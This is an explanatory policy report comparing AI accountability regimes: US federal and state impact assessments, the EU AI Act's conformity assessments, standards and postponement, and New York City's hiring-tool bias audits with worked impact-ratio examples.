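The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to complete an assessment for each high-impact use of AI. The assessment must cover the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the schedule for reassessment. It must also include an internal reviewer's findings and the signature of the official who accepts the risk. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish the full assessment.

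An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum safeguards, including the assessment, for a particular system. The officer must decide in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report its waivers to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt.

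The second ground for a waiver is broad. The officer who judges whether an obstacle is "unacceptable" must also promote AI within the agency, so the public summaries have some importance as a check.

FedScoop found that only a handful of agencies were late in April 2026, which suggests that most had at least a process in place. But outsiders can't judge the quality of the assessments without seeing them, because an agency can meet the deadline with either a careful analysis or the same paragraph pasted repeatedly.

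### California's risk assessments

California used privacy law to require impact assessments from private companies. Regulations of the California Privacy Protection Agency, in effect since January 2026, require larger businesses to assess several kinds of risky data processing, including the use of automated technology for significant decisions about employment, lending, housing, education or health care. Automated technology is covered only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a company can argue, as in New York, that its recruiters make the decisions.

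The company must describe the processing, its benefits, its possible harms to consumers and the planned safeguards, and then record whether it will go ahead. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits, but the company itself decides whether they do. It has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment for processing that began before 2026 and continues.

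From April 2028, companies must send the agency basic information about their assessments, and an executive must attest under penalty of perjury that the company carried them out. If the agency or the attorney general demands the full documents, the company must hand them over within 30 days. The attestation makes it risky to skip an assessment, though an executive can truthfully attest to a poor one.

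### Colorado's duty of care and its repeal

Colorado went further in 2024 with Senate Bill 24-205, which required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact caused by AI. Most deployers had to run a risk-management programme. They also had to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification, covering the risk of discrimination, the data, the system's performance and limitations, and the plans for monitoring.

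A deployer that followed the act's rules could claim a legal presumption that it had used reasonable care, so the assessment was also part of its defence. The attorney general could demand the assessment, but the public could not obtain it through an open-records request. Deployers that discovered discrimination had to report it to the attorney general within 90 days.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but stated reservations about its complexity and its effect on the state's technology industry, and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Companies objected that "reasonable care" was too vague to plan around and that small firms could not afford the paperwork. Legislators tried to revise the act in spring 2025 and failed. At a special session that August, negotiators could not agree on how to divide responsibility between developers and deployers,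 and legislators only postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

Meanwhile, federal politicians were trying to stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. The order singled out Colorado's act on the ground that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

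A court can block a state law, although an executive order cannot repeal one. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to stop Colorado's act, arguing among other things that it violated the company's freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined on xAI's side, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it restricted discrimination but exempted efforts to increase diversity.

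Legislators replaced the act the following month. The lawsuit probably sped up the repeal, but the governor and the industry had wanted a rewrite for two years, and a state working group had already proposed one in March.

Senate Bill 26-189 removed the duty of care and the requirements to run risk-management programmes, complete annual assessments and report discrimination. It kept the developer's duty to document the tool for deployers, and people's rights to learn about an adverse decision, correct wrong data and ask for human review. Ordinary discrimination law still applies.

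The new act's sponsors presented it as a workable compromise. The argument for it is that it gives people information they can use. A rejected applicant gets a letter explaining the decision, whereas under the old act she could not have read the company's risk analysis. It is also easier to check whether a business has met its duties, such as sending the letter within thirty days.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, has long argued that companies should have to test and assess a system before they use it on anyone. The argument is persuasive in Colorado, where a rejected job applicant's explanation will cover only her own case. A Colorado act that never took effect would have required employers to look for discrimination across all applicants in an annual assessment, though it is unknown how honestly they would have done so.

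### Does writing the assessment change the system?

A weakness of all these laws is that the person who writes the assessment usually works for the organisation that wants to use the system, often in the unit that asked for it. In Canada's two employment insurance assessments, the respondent worked in the branch that delivers the benefits. Someone in that position knows the programme well but has little reason to search hard for grounds to delay the system.

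Supporters reply that the process of writing an assessment matters as well as the document. A team that has to ask early on who could be harmed and how people will appeal can still change the design easily, whereas a regulator who finds a flaw after launch can only order repairs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms*, which draws on a trial in British health care, considers assessments a useful step from principles to practice. Canadian officials told the World Privacy Forum that teams with a mix of expertise produce better assessments. This is plausible, since a lawyer or a benefits officer may notice a problem that an engineer would miss, but these officials are not neutral because they run the process they are judging.

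The argument also depends on assessments being done early, and governments have a poor record of this. The Scottish Government's literature review *Impact assessment in governments* found several studies that criticised assessments for coming after the key policy decisions. Some health assessments never reached the decision-makers because they were not finished in time. An assessment written that late can still inform the public, but it can do little to improve the design.

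Canada could test the supporters' claim with documents that departments already have to produce. A department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, so comparing the two would show whether it had added an appeal process, dropped a source of data or merely revised its answers. But departments have to publish only the final version. The Government of Canada's *Old Age Security Extended Absence Leave Prioritization* (2024), which assesses a pension system, is an exception. The government published it before the system was in use and promised an updated version before deployment. If other departments did the same, researchers could count how often a design changed between the two versions and check whether a peer reviewer had asked for the change.

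## The EU's checks before sale and their postponement

The AI Act requires only some deployers to write an impact assessment. Its heaviest duties fall on the provider, which must show that a high-risk system meets the act's requirements before selling it. The EU has long required this procedure, called a conformity assessment, for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The duties for hiring, credit and welfare systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them by sixteen months.

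### From design to the CE mark

Suppose the company that sells the insurer its scoring software is building a new version, to go on sale after the duties begin. Article 9 requires the company to manage risks for as long as the product is in use. It must identify and reduce possible harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, from both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Its engineers might notice that the software marks people down for gaps in employment, which hurts parents and people who have been ill, and stop it from using that information. Some risk will remain, and the company decides whether it is acceptable.

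Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination. If past recruiters preferred men, for example, software that learns from their decisions will probably prefer men too. To test for ethnic bias, the provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR specially protects. The act lets it use this information if no other data would do, but it must restrict access and delete the information once it has corrected the bias. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the duties, gives deployers a similar permission, so the insurer may run such a test too, though the new provision doesn't require it to.

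The provider must describe the design, the data and the tests in technical documentation (Article 11), finish it before sale and keep it for ten years. The software must log events automatically (Article 12), so that an investigator could, for example, trace a sudden change in scores to a particular update. The act does not list what the log must contain for hiring tools.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. The provider chooses a measure, tests the software against thresholds it set in advance, and states the accuracy in the instructions it gives the insurer (Article 13). It must also design the software so that a person can oversee it (Article 14). Article 17 requires a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data handling, incident reports and monitoring after sale, and a clear account of who in the company is responsible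 for what.

When the software is ready, the provider carries out the conformity assessment under Article 43. It checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that the technical documentation shows compliance with the other requirements, and that its staff developed the software as the documentation describes. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity (Article 47), taking sole responsibility for the system, and adds the CE mark also found on toys and phone chargers (Article 48), which can be digital for software. Once it has registered the system in the EU database, the provider can start selling it without any outsider having examined it. The provider must repeat the assessment only if it substantially modifies the system.

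Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows that the Omnibus left most of this sequence unchanged. The changes mainly help smaller companies. Medium-sized firms that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small business may now use a simplified form for the technical documentation. Most small and medium-sized businesses may now simplify parts of their quality management system, which only the very smallest could do before.

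### Who checks the system and who sees the result

Some systems need an outside assessment by a notified body, usually a private testing or certification company designated by a national authority. The body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and it can ask for the training data and run its own tests. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate and then periodically audits the quality management system.

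Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body. These systems identify people at a distance, sort them by biometric traits or infer their emotions. Even so, providers may assess these systems themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has officially recognised.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | What authorities receive | What the public receives |
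|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education, welfare and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider | A registration, and the documentation if they ask | Usually the declaration and the instructions for use, through the EU database |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | The same, plus any certificate | The same, plus any certificate |
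| Biometrics, without such standards | A notified body | The same, plus the certificate | The same, plus the certificate |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | Any certificate, and the documentation if they ask | The CE mark, but no entry in the AI database |

The table simplifies the rules for police and migration authorities, whose entries are not public. When these authorities use biometric systems, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

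The public will be able to read the provider's claims about the hiring tool but not the evidence for them. The instructions must state the tool's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups. The rejected applicant could look up these figures if she knew the product's name. The test results and the reasons for accepting the remaining risks stay with the provider until an authority asks for them.

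The act's preamble justifies self-assessment for an initial phase on the grounds that certifiers have limited experience with such systems. A notified body would add an outsider who can refuse approval, which Canada's self-scored questionnaire lacks at its lowest level. But the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, so the body has a commercial reason to be accommodating. The Omnibus makes an exception for companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for it and assigns the work to a notified body, though the provider still pays.

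The European Union tried to avoid checking regulated products twice. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices may also assess the AI inside them, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Some product laws let manufacturers certify their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep that option only if they also apply standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the AI system itself.

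A provider's own evaluation, however careful, does not replace the official conformity assessment. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (January 2026) evaluated a system that reads emotions from faces, using a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It concludes that the exercise was useful as a structured evaluation but was not a conformity assessment, and that the catalogue creates no presumption of compliance. Emotion recognition is a biometric use, so until harmonised standards cover the relevant requirements, a company selling such a system under the new rules would need a notified body to assess it.

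### What a harmonised standard does

The act gives providers no number for judging whether their data are "sufficiently representative". *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that the act describes outcomes and processes rather than "design recipes". This follows the approach EU product law has used since 1985, in which legislators write the essential requirements and standards organisations work out the technical details.

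For AI, the standards organisations are CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are the national standards bodies. In 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to which more than 1,000 experts now contribute, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The Commission requests a standard, the committee drafts it, the public can comment, and the national bodies vote. If the Commission then finds that the standard satisfies the legal requirement, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.

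Following a harmonised standard gives a provider a definite target, because its system is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A regulator can still find a violation, but it has to produce evidence against the presumption. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that departs from them has to persuade the regulator by other means, which involves more work and more legal risk.

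In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asks for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It also asks for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. There is disagreement over how specific the standards should be. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the Commission's Joint Research Centre favours a few requirements for all sectors, with sector-specific rules only when strictly necessary. The paper itself argues for robustness standards that take account of context. A general standard is quicker to write and easier for a company with many products to follow, but a rule loose enough to cover both a CV-ranking tool and a medical scanner may leave the hard choices to the provider.

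### Private committees and fundamental rights

Some of those choices are as much about ethics as engineering. Suppose the provider tests its software on 400 old applications, half from men and half from women, and that experts consider 100 of the men and 60 of the women qualified. The software shortlists 50 men and 30 women, all of them qualified. This satisfies a definition of fairness called equalised opportunity, because qualified men and qualified women had the same 50% chance of being shortlisted. But the software shortlisted 25% of all the men and only 15% of all the women, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. As long as it shortlists only qualified people, it cannot satisfy both definitions.

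The AI Act doesn't say which definition of fairness applies or how far a system may fall short of it. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises the act for requiring providers to avoid discrimination without giving them a way to measure fairness. The paper cites the 2021 proposal, but the final text doesn't provide a measure either. Teodorescu and colleagues want standards bodies and industry experts to develop one.

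This worries people who think elected legislators should decide such questions. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group said that large technology companies dominated the committee, and that the public could not find out who its members worked for or read its minutes. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients. The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the group argued that the people who write them should work as openly as other lawmakers.

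In its reply, the European Commission said that it did not know who employed the experts. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. The Commission also argued that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so the public's right to read the law does not yet cover it. That is a reasonable account of the case law, but it means that outsiders cannot see the minutes of the debate while it can still change the text, and have no right to see them afterwards.

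On the industry's influence, the Commission pointed to a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is some evidence against the claim that industry dominates the committee, but a headcount doesn't show who writes the drafts or who can afford to attend every meeting. The Commission acknowledges that consumer groups and trade unions struggle with the length and cost of standards work, even with EU subsidies. ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, receives about €1.37 million a year for its work on all products, not just AI. Large companies do not run everything, however, since an association of small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management.

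The Commission's main defence is that somebody has to supply the detail, and that this takes engineers who know how the systems work. An inspector cannot test whether a tool is "appropriately" accurate without a measure, a test method and a threshold. This is a strong argument for having standards. Without an agreed measure of fairness, each provider will choose its own in private, probably to suit its own results, which is less open than having a committee of 1,000 people choose one.

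It is a weaker reply to the complaint about who should decide. Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, which create the same presumption, but the Commission said in its reply that it had no plans to do so. It can refuse to cite a bad standard, and Parliament and the member states can object to a standard after the Commission cites it. But the Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard fits the law. The choice between equalised opportunity and demographic parity could count as technical content because the law is compatible with either.

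The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in its decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). It concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The Commission's record supports the finding about substance. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together.

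The Commission also rejected an international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet Article 17, partly because it uses a different concept of risk. In ISO management standards, risk generally means uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, so a company could manage its legal and financial risks well under the standard and still reject qualified women. The act covers risk of harm to other people.

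### How the deadlines slipped

The European Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. They missed the April deadline, and on 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final text of the act. It called the subject "technically complex and novel" but extended the deadline only to 31 August, ten weeks later. The standards bodies missed that deadline too, according to the European Parliament.

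The high-risk duties were less than a year away when the Commission proposed simpler digital rules on 19 November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication. The Commission wanted those duties to start once standards or other guidance were ready, with a final date if they never were. Legislators preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan around.

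The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators had expected to agree in late April, but a dispute over Annex I, the list of product-safety laws, delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved the final text on 16 June, and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, did so on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, the day the presidents of both institutions signed it. (Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date, which does not match the regulation.) It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

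The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

Soon afterwards, by the end of July, CEN and CENELEC had published the first standard, EN 18286. It specifies how a provider should set up and maintain its quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that it became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

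EN 18286 helps a provider show that it is well organised, as Article 17 requires. It does not create a presumption that the provider's data are representative or its software accurate, and the standards for those requirements were still in development in October. The Commission's request to the standards bodies expires on 28 February 2027, and the Commission may have to renew it if the work takes longer. The duties start in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready, unless legislators amend the act again.

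### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111 of the act, as amended by the Omnibus, providers and deployers of high-risk systems on the market before the new dates must meet the high-risk duties only if the design changes significantly after the relevant date. For systems intended for public authorities, they must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The exemption also covers copies sold later. The European Union explains in the regulation's preamble that the exemption applies to a whole "type and model" once a provider has lawfully placed a single unit on the market. If the scoring company sells its software to one insurer on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version to others for years without a conformity assessment. The act would not require those insurers to assign someone to oversee the software. A life insurer that prices policies with an old, unchanged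 system would not have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment either. The GDPR, discrimination law and the act's bans still apply.

A fair argument for such a rule is that a company that followed the law when it launched a product should not have to withdraw it overnight. With physical products, the problem also disappears as old models wear out. Software doesn't wear out, but most companies update it often, so whether an old system comes under the act depends largely on which updates count as significant. The act's original preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the act defines partly by what the provider planned for in its first conformity assessment, but an old system never had such an assessment.

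The rule may also discourage improvements. If the provider discovers in 2028 that its software undervalues women's experience, retraining it could trigger the whole set of duties, while leaving it alone would not. Discrimination law still gives the provider and its customers a reason to fix the problem if someone finds it, but a provider exempt from Article 10 has no duty under the act to look for it.

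### Reasons for the delay and the cost of compliance

The European Union said it postponed the checks because standards and guidance were lacking and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Without these, it argued, companies would have faced much higher costs, and national authorities might have interpreted the rules in different ways. It said the change would not reduce the level of protection. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks, which will have to comply for their credit-scoring systems, welcomed the extra time.

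In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing the core rules and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some of them, such as the transparency rules. More than a hundred civil society organisations and trade unions had already attacked the Commission's wider plans for digital law as a rollback of people's rights. Critics of the delay point out that companies are already using these systems on people, who will wait longer for the safeguards. Legislators had also given companies two years to prepare, and the companies that used that time gained no advantage from it.

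The case for delay is strongest for biometric systems. Without harmonised standards, their providers need a notified body, and if there are too few of these, even a careful company cannot lawfully bring a new product to market. The case is weaker for hiring and credit tools, because their providers assess themselves. A company does not need a European standard to keep a log, document its training data or tell customers how accurate its software is. Legislators could have started those duties on time and postponed only the ones that depend on detailed test methods.

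Linking the law's timetable to the standards also gives some of the companies that help write the standards an incentive to delay them, because those companies benefit when the standards are late. There is no sign that anyone stalled deliberately, and the novelty of the subject may well explain the delay. But people subject to hiring and credit systems had no comparable influence over the timetable.

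When the Commission proposed the act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Mills reports a more recent estimate of up to €40,400 per system, which is more than twice as high, but it covers only certain systems and may not count the same things.

The postponement will probably make compliance somewhat cheaper, although Mills argues that it only gives companies more time. Providers that wait for the standards avoid writing documentation they may have to redo, and the simplified forms should save smaller firms some work. But the savings from waiting depend on the standards arriving well before December 2027. If they arrive in autumn 2027, providers will have spent most of the extra sixteen months without the technical detail that the delay was supposed to give them.

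## Independent bias audits and New York City's hiring law

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool will usually assess its own product. New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires an employer that uses such a tool to get a bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The research institute Data & Society noted in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the law is one of the first to mandate an independent audit of algorithms for bias. Because the summaries are public, researchers have been able to collect them and examine the law's results.

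### What the law requires each year

Employers and employment agencies may use a covered tool to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. They must post on their websites the audit date, a summary of the results and the date they began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must tell applicants who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess.

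New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), published with the city's rules and answers to common questions, sets the minimum content of an audit. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours members of each sex, of seven racial and ethnic groups, and of the fourteen combinations of the two. The auditor does not have to examine age or disability, or check whether the people the tool favours do the job better.

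The rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of "objective and impartial judgment". They exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor (the tool's seller), or have a direct or significant indirect financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, so anyone else can do the job. A vendor may commission an audit of its tool for customers to rely on, but the employer is responsible if there is no valid audit.

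No audit result, however bad, bars a tool from use. The city's rules give the example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Twelve of 16 Hispanic men score above the median, but only three of 12 Asian women do, so the women's rate is a third of the men's. An employer could post those figures and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

The employer might still be violating discrimination law, but a different agency enforces that law. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checks whether employers have an audit and give notice. According to the City of New York's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), the department passes complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Local Law 144 does not require either agency to read the audits and follow up on the worst ones.

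### Impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

That is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Under US federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, even unintentionally. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer may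 be able to justify a ratio below 0.8, and a ratio above it does not rule out discrimination. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio.

The ratio is unreliable for small groups. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, and their impact ratio is 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain why and still publish the group's size and rate. This avoids some meaningless figures, but it often leaves the smallest groups without a ratio.

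Many tools score people and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. An auditor can calculate this rate without knowing the employer's cutoff, but few employers interview half of their applicants, so the rate may not reflect how groups fare at the cutoff actually used.

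The insurer in the earlier example received 400 applications, and its recruiter opened only the 50 with the highest scores. Suppose 200 applicants were men and 200 were women, and that 100 of each scored above the median. The audit would report a perfect impact ratio of 1.0. But if the top 50 were 35 men and 15 women, the recruiter would have opened 17.5% of the men's applications and 7.5% of the women's. The impact ratio at the recruiter's cutoff would be 0.43, and the law does not require anyone to calculate it.

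### Applicants of unknown sex or race

When auditors sort applicants into groups by sex and race, the city does not allow them to guess, for example by inferring ethnicity from a surname. Auditors exclude applicants whose sex or race is unknown from the calculation, and the summary must state how many there were.

If the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women also included 20 applicants of unknown sex, the published ratio would still be 0.8. But if all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be 40/120, or 33%, if none of them advanced, and 60/120, or 50%, if all of them did. Dividing by the men's rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.67 and 1.0, so the true ratio could be well below four-fifths, or the tool could be selecting men and women at the same rate.

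More generally, if a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of whom advanced, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, then:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the bounds on the impact ratio. This simplifies the calculation by holding the other groups' rates fixed, although some of the 20 may be men. The table shows how much the ratio depends on what the auditor assumes or finds out.

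| The 20 applicants of unknown sex | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40/100 | 0.80 |
| All women | 40/120 to 60/120 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| Half women, like the known applicants | 40/110 to 50/110 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Any mix, but the auditor knows that 9 of the 20 advanced | 40/111 to 49/109 | 0.72 to 0.90 |

The law does not require the last row, although an employer could produce it with almost no effort because it knows which applicants advanced even when it doesn't know their sex.

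Missing data matter most for small groups. The city's longer example includes 250 people of unknown sex or race. Suppose it was their race that was missing. The published impact ratio for Black applicants, of whom there are 390, is 0.84, and the bounds run from 0.51 to 1.27. For the 41 Native American applicants, the published ratio is 0.85 and the bounds run from 0.12 to 1.78, which is to say that the audit reveals next to nothing about them. (A ratio above 1 means that the group would have overtaken the most selected one.)

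### An audit of 116 audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city kept no central register that they knew of, so the six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports, which often covered several tools or jobs. Counting each combination of tool and job separately gave 116 audits.

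They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so this is another case of null compliance, and the gap between the two figures does not show how many companies broke the rules.

Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The researchers also split each audit's results into sets, with one tool's results by race as one set and its results by sex as another. Of these sets, 23% contained a ratio below 0.8. The percentage for whole audits is higher because a single low ratio in any set is enough to count the whole audit.

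All the low ratios came from breakdowns by race or by race and sex together, and none from breakdowns by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, the tool had selected a non-White group at less than four-fifths of the rate for a White group. In the other 59%, the favoured and disfavoured groups varied with no clear pattern.

These figures look much worse than those of Wright and colleagues, who found that 96% of the 386 ratios in their smaller collection were above 0.8. The difference is largely because the 53% figure counts audits with at least one low ratio, while Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios. A full audit contains 23 ratios, and if each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one that did. Real ratios are not independent, but this calculation shows that 53% is not in itself a sign of widespread discrimination.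 Some of the low ratios probably reflect chance in small groups, and others may reflect biased tools, but it is often impossible to tell which from the summaries alone.

Missing data also make the audits' results harder to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds on the impact ratios wherever an audit disclosed the number missing. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to the group being assessed, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, 28% would be.

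Both percentages measure the share of published ratios that could hide a shortfall, not the share of tools that discriminate. The researchers consider the assumption behind the 70% unlikely to hold. They also doubt the milder assumption, because previous research on how employers collect data suggests that people who leave the questions blank differ from those who answer. Even under the milder assumption, though, more than a quarter of the ratios could hide a breach of the four-fifths rule.

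Some audits departed from the city's definitions. An impact ratio is meant to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Those auditors had divided by a lower rate, sometimes because they had left very small groups out of the comparison. This can make a tool look less biased. If the most selected group has a rate of 60% and the auditor divides by another group's 50%, a group with a rate of 42% gets a ratio of 0.84 instead of 0.70.

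The researchers probably missed some audits, and employers that got bad results may not have published them. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring. But the team has released its data and code, so vendors can check the findings.

### Pooled data, random scores and overwritten reports

An audit must normally use historical records of how the tool treated real applicants. An employer can pool its records with those of other companies that use the same tool, even if they hire for different jobs. It can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

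Pooling is useful because a small firm may not hire enough people in a year to support any calculation. But the average can conceal what happens at a particular company. One employer might interview everyone with a score above 60 and another only those above 90, with very different effects on women. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. They also found apparently identical results in reports from different companies, including JetBlue, Pfizer and Burlington, which all used tools by the vendor HireVue. The rules may well permit this, but an audit posted by Pfizer may mostly reflect hiring at other companies.

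When there is too little historical data, the auditor can use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports did so. In one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a standard random-number function. Random scores favour no group, so apart from chance every group will get a ratio near 1, even if the tool itself is biased. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

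The summaries also left out basic facts. In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires, and in 62% they could not find the job it was used for. They found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Employers or auditors often posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the old one. One report disappeared before the researchers had properly archived it, and they had to drop it from the study. Employers must keep a summary online for six months after they last use the tool, but the rules do not expressly require them to keep last year's summary alongside the new one. A rejected applicant who sues two years later may find that the audit from the year she applied is no longer online.

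Some companies nevertheless drew broad conclusions from these documents. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. An audit based entirely on test data came with a dashboard that showed every result in green. One auditor marked tools as "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

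### Who chooses and pays the auditor

New York's rules bar auditors from owning shares in a client but let them depend on its fees. The employer or vendor picks the auditor and can pick another the next year. Evidence from older kinds of audit suggests that who picks and pays the auditor affects the findings. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) reviews research on inspections of factories, cars, nursing homes and company accounts. In a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one.

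A bias audit leaves less room for leniency than a factory inspection, because much of it is arithmetic. But the auditor still decides which months of data to use, whether to pool them, which small groups to leave out and which group to compare the others with. Each choice can move a ratio above or below 0.8, and an auditor who hopes to keep the client has a reason to make choices that favor the client. No study has yet tested whether New York's auditors do this.

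Selling other services to the same client adds to the pressure. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning consulting fees from it. Enron's accounts overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, which observers widely blame on Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client. In response, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges. The act also required the partner who leads an audit to rotate off after some years.

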